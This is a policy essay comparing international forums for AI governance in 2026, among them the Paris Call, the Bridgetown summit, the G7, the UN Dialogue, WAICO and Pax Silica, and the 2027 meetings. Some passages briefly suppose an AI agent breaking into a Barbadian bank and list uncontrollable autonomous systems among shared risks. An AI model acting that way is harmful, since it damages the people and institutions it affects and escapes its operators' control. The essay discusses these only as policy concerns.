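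A working channel between Washington and Beijing could make everybody safer by preventing either from mistaking an accident for an attack. But if the same incident affected a central bank in Dhaka, the bank would have to wait for one of them to tell it. The arrangement excludes other countries, although the two rivals might not have agreed to exchange sensitive information in a larger group.

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call, which came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to install mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers and recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale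 damage, including across borders. The signatories also want a public repository of testing methods and results, which a small country could use without paying for its own research.

The Dutch government's list names nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, is the only African signatory listed. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

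Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. The Paris Call's signatories set no shared limits on risk, and developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". The signatories refer to inequality even less than those of the Call for Control. They want AI to be "widely available to all", but otherwise they mainly hope that existing networks will make tests more accessible to countries in different regions.

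The shutdown promise is also unequal because it leaves control of shutdowns with the developer. If a company in San Francisco turns off a dangerous model, a clinic in Freetown that relies on it loses the service too, perhaps without warning or a substitute. Signing gives Sierra Leone no say in that decision.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The organisers expected about 150 participants in person and online, roughly as many as came to Bletchley. They included ministers from Finland and Norway, company leaders, heads of safety institutes and members of the Scientific Panel. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts.

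Barbados put the word "safety" back in the title of its meeting, nine months after India had dropped it from its declaration. Barbados is a small island developing state, though the World Bank classes it as high-income. The organisers excluded military AI but gave one of the roundtables to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. Governments could therefore discuss both safety and the AI divide at the same meeting on the same day.

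At the summit, Guterres called for talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica lists its proposed elements: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for every country to put these into practice. He wanted governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

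Gill had said of the framework beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries could use it to build national safety systems. A small ministry would save time by adapting a common method for testing models before buying them. But governments and companies could ignore the framework. Guterres wanted independent and credible oversight, which is hard to reconcile with an optional scheme unless countries refuse to buy models that have not passed independent tests.

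Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies address the shortage of computing power by setting up regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, and giving each country a basic level of access. The idea resembles the shared facility that Indian officials had hoped to finance after New Delhi. A regional pool could let researchers in the Caribbean test a model in Haitian Creole or adapt a free one for local schools. They still could not train a competitor to the leading models, so the pool would only reduce their dependence.

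Mottley made the most concrete demand. According to allAfrica, she agreed in an interview at the summit that a frontier company should have to pay if its AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to block the company's models in an emergency, and said this power "has to be a condition of the sale".

Her condition would reverse the arrangement in the Paris Call by giving the customer's government a switch. It could work for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the company or local networks can block connections from Barbados. It would be much harder to apply to a model that people have already downloaded. It would not stop an attack from abroad by an agent that nobody in Barbados had bought, although the duty to pay could cover this case. If banks and hospitals depended on the model, cutting it off would also do some damage.

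Barbados also has little bargaining power. It has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could decide the market was not worth the trouble. The condition would be more effective if the Caribbean states imposed it together, or if larger buyers adopted it. Macron told the summit by video that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of access to markets. The European market is large enough to make that threat credible, and smaller countries could benefit if companies then offered the same terms everywhere.

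Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he wanted it to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI, which is a reason for caution about his advice, but Shettima, who was not selling it, had asked for much the same thing.

The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also sought support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded her country's Call for Control, while her ministry highlighted the demand that countries share AI's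 benefits more evenly.

Because there were no negotiations, the organisers could publish both demands on the day without settling how much money or effort each should get. Including both will be harder if governments take up Guterres's framework, because the United States will resist a clause on independent oversight, and a clause on support for every country will need donors, which the UN's capacity fund still lacked.

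### Safety capacity as an equality issue

Guterres told the summit that countries' ability to manage AI risks "remains deeply unequal". Focusing on this gap is the most promising way to join the safety and inequality agendas. A few countries build the models, but the countries that use them also face the risks. A country that cannot test a model before using it, or recover when it fails, will suffer more from the same failure than a country that can. On this view, teaching officials in Lusaka to test AI and respond to attacks reduces inequality as well as risk.

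Wiaterek and colleagues support this with a comparison to nuclear power. The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on a reactor at Bataan that never operated, which they attribute to ignoring local risks such as limited engineering capacity and environmental hazards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, builds safety standards into its programmes for transferring technology. The Bataan case is less clear than they suggest, because politics and allegations of corruption also helped to keep the plant closed. But it illustrates how a poor country can waste scarce money on imported technology if nobody checks early enough whether it suits local conditions.

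The argument is most convincing for failures that depend on place, such as a health chatbot that misunderstands a local language. Testers in Sierra Leone can find mistakes in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language, that a developer in California has little reason to look for. The AI divide already disadvantages the patients who benefit. The Scientific Panel argued similarly for local-language tests in a brief published just before the summit. Incident response is equally useful, since a hospital must recover its records whether a person or an AI agent attacked it.

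The argument is weaker for the largest risks. If a frontier model helped someone create a pandemic, a testing office in Lusaka would probably have had no chance to prevent it. Prevention would depend on the developer and its government. Zambia would get more protection from disease surveillance and well-staffed clinics, which are justified without any appeal to AI policy. Local capacity can therefore supplement, but not replace, control of frontier models at the source.

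Poor countries may also be less exposed for now, because fewer of their services run on computers. A ministry that keeps land records on paper cannot lose them to an AI agent. Its exposure will grow as it adopts the technology, so safety capacity becomes more urgent as capacity-building succeeds. This is a good reason to fund the two together. It also partly answers Nigeria's point, since a country that can recover from failures can adopt AI more boldly.

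Cost is a more serious objection. Canada's safety institute has an average budget of C$10 million a year. If the 15 member states of the Caribbean Community shared an institute with the same budget, they would each pay about C$670,000 a year on average. Skilled staff may be a tighter limit than money. A small country may have only a handful of engineers who could test a frontier model, and they could instead be building a payments system or teaching. For such a government, safety work can displace other work, even if the evidence for displacement among rich donors is thin.

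Testing also doesn't necessarily give a country power over developers. Officials in Freetown who find that a model fails in Krio cannot make the developer fix it, and neither can the research network launched in New Delhi. The officials could refuse to buy the model, cut it off as Mottley proposed, or publish the finding where larger customers will see it. The repository that the Paris Call's signatories promised could help them reach those customers, if its managers accept results from small countries as readily as those from Britain.

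The argument also doesn't cover every kind of inequality. A national testing office may check whether a model leaks state secrets but not whether it rejects women's loan applications. The office will not raise data labellers' wages, and a government that spies on its citizens could use new technical skills to spy more effectively. Whether safety capacity helps people within a country depends on what the office tests for and whether the people harmed can complain to it.

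## Small forums and universal forums compared

At the end of 2026, a government that wants help testing AI models can ask at an AI summit, through the G7's partner group, at the UN or in one of several newer groupings. The table rates the three main forums on six criteria.

| Criterion | AI summits | G7 Hiroshima Process | UN Dialogue and Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Medium: 90 countries endorsed the last declaration, but the host picks the subject | Low: the G7 writes the texts and others endorse them | High: every member state may attend |
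| Speed | Medium: quick at first, now slowing | High: a code of conduct in five months | Low: 33 months from expert group to first Dialogue |
| Leverage over frontier developers and their governments | Medium: companies make promises, all voluntary | Medium: includes the United States but not China | Low: no access to models, and American opposition |
| Breadth of agenda | Medium: changes with the host | Medium: safety and rights, little on development | High: everything except military AI |
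| Money for poorer countries | Medium: pledges, with most payments unconfirmed | Low: none attached to the code | Low: the proposed fund is empty |
| Follow-through | Medium: safety institutes and a scientific report | Medium: regular company reports that nobody verifies | Medium: the Panel has reported, but only one more Dialogue is certain |

The UN is clearly the most representative forum, even though about 30 governments did not attend its Geneva meeting in July. The summits rank second because they now involve far more countries than the Bletchley summit did.

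The summits used to be frequent, but the gaps between them have grown from seven months to nine, then twelve, and now sixteen. If AI agents keep improving at the pace the Scientific Panel reports, their capacity for software tasks will grow roughly five- to sixteenfold between the New Delhi summit and the next one.

None of the three forums has much leverage over frontier developers, but the American government does. Tanner and colleagues report that the government delayed the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The G7 and the summits rate above the UN mainly because senior American officials still take part in them and companies have made commitments there.

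A broader agenda leaves less time for each theme. A two-day meeting with four themes, for example, has half a day for each. The UN's agenda became the broadest when the Panel took up loss of control alongside jobs, rights and the AI divide.

The summits rank first on money only because donors have announced funding there. G7 governments could pay for much more, but they spend mostly at home. For example, Britain's latest Budget put £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

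The summits have also produced the most lasting results, since the safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report survived each change of theme. Tanner and colleagues point out an imbalance at the UN, where the Panel has a three-year remit but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more Dialogue.

### Why keep a forum small

Policymakers in rich countries have three main reasons to prefer small forums, according to Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI shortly before the Bletchley summit. A small group can agree faster. Few countries develop the most advanced AI, so those few can reduce much of the risk by themselves. Rules that begin in a small group can also spread, as a minimum corporate tax did from the OECD and the G20 to more than 130 countries.

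Small groups agree faster partly because fewer governments can block a clause. If each government had an independent 5% chance of blocking it, seven governments would all accept it 70% of the time, and 28 governments would do so 24% of the time. With 193 governments, the chance would be about one in 20,000. The UN's real odds are much better because governments negotiate in blocs. The General Assembly can also settle a dispute by vote, as it did when Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future. But outvoting the United States on frontier AI would achieve little, because the vote would not bind it.

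A small forum can also choose its experts. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires specialists, and some of their methods are too dangerous to publish. A few safety institutes can share those methods more safely than 193 delegations can.

The United States and China hold about 90% of leading AI computing power, a fact that supporters of small forums often cite. It is a poor argument for the G7, which excludes China. It supports direct talks between the two countries, or a summit like Bletchley that both attend. The argument also applies only to dangers that start with frontier developers. A bank in Mumbai can run biased lending software without a large computing cluster, so the two countries' share of computing power gives them no special claim to write the rules for it.

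### What wider membership adds

Adan thinks policymakers underrate the case for including the Global South. Part of the case is that countries that supply data labelling understand a side of the industry that rich countries rarely see, and many face AI problems that are less common elsewhere. For example, a Kenyan labour inspector may know which contractors underpay the people who filter a model's training data, while few officials in Washington would.

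She also argues that governments are more likely to adopt rules they helped to write. She cites two agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which she says "seemingly faltered" because they left others out. That explanation is doubtful, because both agreements were hurt mainly by opposition within rich countries. France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998 after campaigns by citizens' groups, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after street protests. The two cases are therefore better evidence for involving the public than for involving more governments.

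Wider membership also leaves developers fewer places to escape the rules. Adan gives the example of biological design tools, which can need comparatively little computing power. If one country lets a developer publish a tool that helps people build weapons, anyone in the world can download it. This safety argument for inclusion will grow stronger as advanced capabilities become cheaper. It is weaker for the largest models, because only a few dozen countries have data centres suited to developing them.

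A model released in California can spread false stories in Ghana, so in fairness Ghanaians have a claim to be heard, even if their government adds no expertise and its inclusion doesn't make the rules work better. Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023), in *Minding the AI Power Gap*, complained that most discussion of AI's effects and regulation took place in countries with 1.3 billion people, while the 6.7 billion in low- and middle-income countries received little attention. They wrote this two weeks after the Bletchley summit, where China and India had seats. Those two countries have more than a third of the world's people, so the contrast describes the 2023 debate as a whole better than it describes that year's most prominent meeting.

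Finally, Adan warned that if Western countries shut out the Global South, rivals, most likely China, would fill the gap.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). If none of them was among the first 29, at least 34 countries have now signed.

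African countries made up about a third of the founders by AsiaOne's count, compared with 13% of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Participants at the meeting Tanner and colleagues convened in July remarked on how few Africans were involved, which seems inconsistent with that count unless they meant senior leaders.

WAICO's objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). China is courting developing countries with offers of training and infrastructure, Chen reported from Shanghai in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (2026). The former Mongolian president Nambaryn Enkhbayar told the summit that countries must first be able to take up AI's opportunities, and that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning".

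What members will get is less clear. Participants at the July meeting said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt, than through diplomacy. A university in Vientiane can use those models whether or not Laos belongs to WAICO.

Adan's prediction has therefore come partly true, though exclusion can't be the whole explanation. Brazil, Indonesia and China all attended the Bletchley summit and still signed in Shanghai. China's rivalry with the United States would have given it a reason to build its own organisation even if every Western forum had been open to all.

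The American-led grouping, Pax Silica, concerns supply chains for computer chips, AI and rare-earth metals. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, none of them African, joined at a Washington summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The ten include Argentina, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Germany and the European Union.

The State Department plans to make three awards under Pax Silica, of between $1 million and $50 million each, for a system that speeds up and traces shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. The system will begin with Panama's ports and customs authorities. Even the maximum total of $150 million is small for a project about the world's chip supply, and it would mainly help countries that already trade in these goods. In July, several participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap.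 Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models after the delay to Fable 5.

A smaller group within Pax Silica went further in November, when ten countries signed a declaration in San Francisco against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. No African or Latin American country signed. Transfer controls could keep dangerous technology from criminals, but they could also make it harder for countries outside the group to buy ordinary equipment.

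### Fragmentation and forum shopping

Political scientists debated the merits of having many forums before most of the current ones existed. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of other international regimes to argue that a central institution would have more political power and be more efficient, but might also be slow and brittle, and might have to weaken its rules to attract members. They concluded that the design matters most, because governments could get stuck with an institution that is worse than none.

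They also discussed *forum shopping*, in which a government takes an issue to whichever forum is most likely to decide it the way that government wants. For example, the OECD led the work on the minimum tax that Adan cites, and many African governments thought the result favoured rich countries. In November 2023 they took tax to the UN General Assembly, where developing countries have most of the votes, and won a resolution to begin work on a UN tax convention. Most rich countries voted against the resolution. Forum shopping helped the weaker side in this case, but it also left governments with two sets of tax talks.

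Kazakhstan takes part in both American and Chinese AI initiatives. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026, then signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It also supports the Hiroshima Process. It can seek chips from Washington and training in Shanghai, and may get better terms from each because it could turn to the other.

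This freedom could undermine safety rules. Suppose Pax Silica made its members test every frontier model before public services could use it. A government that found the tests too expensive could turn to a grouping that required none. Competition between the two groupings may therefore bring poorer countries more offers of help but make it harder to attach safety conditions to that help.

Fragmentation is also harder on small governments. Between mid-June and late July 2026, a digital ministry could have sent people to the Pax Silica summit in Washington, three UN meetings in Geneva in one week, and the Shanghai conference. A ministry with two diplomats would have had to miss some of these, while the American and Chinese governments could staff them all.

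Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, in *Global AI governance* (2024), doubted that governments could build a strong central body, citing competition between states, dysfunctional international institutions and disagreement about priorities. They proposed strengthening the links between existing institutions and increasing their capacity. Events in 2026 support their diagnosis, since the two leading powers have spent the year building separate groupings.

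Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go further in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, written for the American think tank Brookings, and treat the lack of a centre as an advantage. They compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one link fails. If one forum stalls, others can continue, and governments can see which approach works best. They expect allies to cooperate most deeply, and their agreements to then spread to larger groups of countries. On military AI, for example, they argue that broad consensus is impossible until the United States and China agree.

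The comparison fits the record fairly well. When the summits turned away from catastrophic risk in 2025, the safety institutes kept testing models, and the UN's Panel took up the subject a year later. A single world body might have dropped the subject altogether.

But the internet also has hubs, and Kerry and colleagues' own map of it shows very little infrastructure in Africa. A country with few connections depends on whoever runs the nearest hub. Similarly, a network of AI forums can spread the work widely while leaving the decisions in Washington, Beijing and a few European capitals. Kerry and colleagues accept that poorer countries need better access, especially to the bodies that write technical standards. A participant at the July meeting suggested that the UN could coordinate other institutions' work, like the conductor of an orchestra. This would help a small ministry, which could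 follow one programme instead of six, provided the other institutions accepted the UN's coordination.

Some new bodies combine features of both kinds of forum. In July the ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose members, about 44 in total, include the leaders of Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and the heads of Nvidia and Amazon. The commission is small, but it gives African governments direct access to companies that control chips and cloud services. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline, so it is unlikely to do much about frontier safety.

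### A shared test for dangerous capabilities

To compare the forums, suppose governments want a common test of whether an AI model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. They would have to agree on the danger, decide which models to test, write the test, get access to the models before release, and settle what happens if one fails.

Governments already agree on much of where to start. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists four dangers that worry officials in very different countries: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. It also reports that South Korean law, a Chinese framework and an American draft bill all single out models trained with around 10²⁶ operations or more. Such a threshold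 would need regular revision because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation.

The G7 could probably write the test fastest, because several of its members have safety institutes with experience of this work. But Chinese developers would have no obligation to take it. The American order of June 2026 asks developers for up to 30 days of voluntary access before release, but rules out requiring a licence. An American company could therefore release a model that failed the test, unless the government found another way to stop it.

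A summit could include both China and the AI companies. But at Seoul, each company kept the right to set its own risk limits, and a summit would probably stall when governments tried to replace those limits with a common one. The next host might also prefer to focus on another subject.

The test would stall earlier at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a global framework for evaluating frontier AI as one of six outcomes for the first two Dialogues. The first session ended without agreement on testing. Governments that fear gatekeeping would want a say in setting the threshold, the Panel has no mandate to test models, and the United States opposes UN control.

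A small group that includes both the United States and China therefore has to start. But if two rivals run a partly secret test, officials in Jakarta have little reason to trust a pass. The group could let a few vetted scientists from other countries observe the test, and could publish the results without the dangerous details. The UN could then help spread the test, because governments with no institute of their own could refuse to buy models that had not passed it.

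### A fund for computing access

If the same governments want to give researchers in poorer countries access to advanced chips, they must agree that the need exists, raise the money, obtain the chips, choose the recipients, and pay for electricity and staff every year.

The UN readily recognises the need for wider access to AI but stalls over funding it. The co-chairs in Geneva listed gaps in computing power among their areas of convergence, and the Center on International Cooperation proposed a framework for AI capacity and access alongside the one for testing.

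The G7 could raise the money within a budget year and is home to many of the suppliers, but it would stall over choosing the recipients. Donors who decide alone tend to favour their allies and their own companies. A G7 fund might offer Kenya credit with an American cloud provider, which would help Kenyan researchers now but tie them to that provider later. It would probably offer Cuba nothing. A summit host would lack the permanent staff a fund needs, since the organisers disband after a few days.

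China wants to supply infrastructure to WAICO's members, so WAICO might seem a suitable host for the project. But Chinese companies may have few advanced chips to spare, because China has a much smaller share of the world's supply than the United States does and American export controls limit what it can buy.

Gruver-Barr and LaForge suggested an arrangement like Gavi, a vaccine partnership that fits neither kind of forum. Its members are governments, foundations, companies and non-profits, and it has immunised nearly 900 million children in developing countries. It can buy vaccines without the agreement of 193 governments. Donor and recipient governments both sit on its board, so donors can see where their money goes and recipients can object to unsuitable conditions.

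Chips are harder to share than vaccines. A vaccinated child may stay protected for decades, while a chip uses electricity every day and becomes outdated within a few years. Gavi can also negotiate low prices because it buys for a large share of the world's children. A computing fund would compete for chips with American technology companies that spend far more. It might do better to rent time on existing machines and focus on work those companies neglect, such as models for African languages.

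The Belmont Forum, the other precedent that Gruver-Barr and LaForge cite, offers a cheaper way to begin. It brings together organisations that fund environmental research, and since 2009 has given hundreds of millions of euros to more than 130 projects involving scientists from 90 countries. Research councils could similarly pay for computing time on joint AI projects without waiting for a UN fund. This would suit universities better than hospitals or ministries, which need computing power every day.

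### The calendar for 2027

The second Global Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May. Its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, must try to get governments to agree on priorities for a review of the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation says the review is due in September. Every UN member may attend the Dialogue, but help for participants from developing countries is still voluntary, as EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026) reported.

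Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that the Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, called for such a process at the first Dialogue. The Swiss government plans to bring together governments, international organisations, scientists, businesses and civil society under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a source of innovation, well-being and social progress, and the conditions for reliable and responsible AI, with no mention of the gap between countries.

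Switzerland has promised that sponsors will have no influence on the Geneva summit's strategy, official agenda or political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). This addresses a complaint about New Delhi. The government expects to spend nearly 6 million Swiss francs organising the event. Campaigners could check the promise more easily if the government also published who proposed each session.

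Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and hosts the group's leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November. The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) puts the G20's share of the world's population at two-thirds, a figure that probably dates from before the African Union joined in 2023. Its membership is limited, but it includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, so it avoids the G7's largest gap. Most African countries share the African Union's one seat, and small states in the Caribbean and the Pacific have no seat.

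Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He has proposed four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. None of the guardrails concerns the AI divide, discrimination or work.

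American opposition is the obvious obstacle. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the same meeting, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The United States also boycotted the G20's 2025 summit in South Africa, according to Rogers (2026), who argues in *Britain’s chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth* that Britain may have to rescue the group.

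Burnham's main offer to countries outside the G20 is to open the institute's expertise on frontier models to other governments. That could help Sierra Leone more than an invitation to Manchester, if the institute trains Sierra Leonean officials or tests models in languages they need. Britain has not said which countries can apply or who will pay. In a written answer to Parliament on 27 November, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said the government would share its full G20 priorities after the Miami summit.
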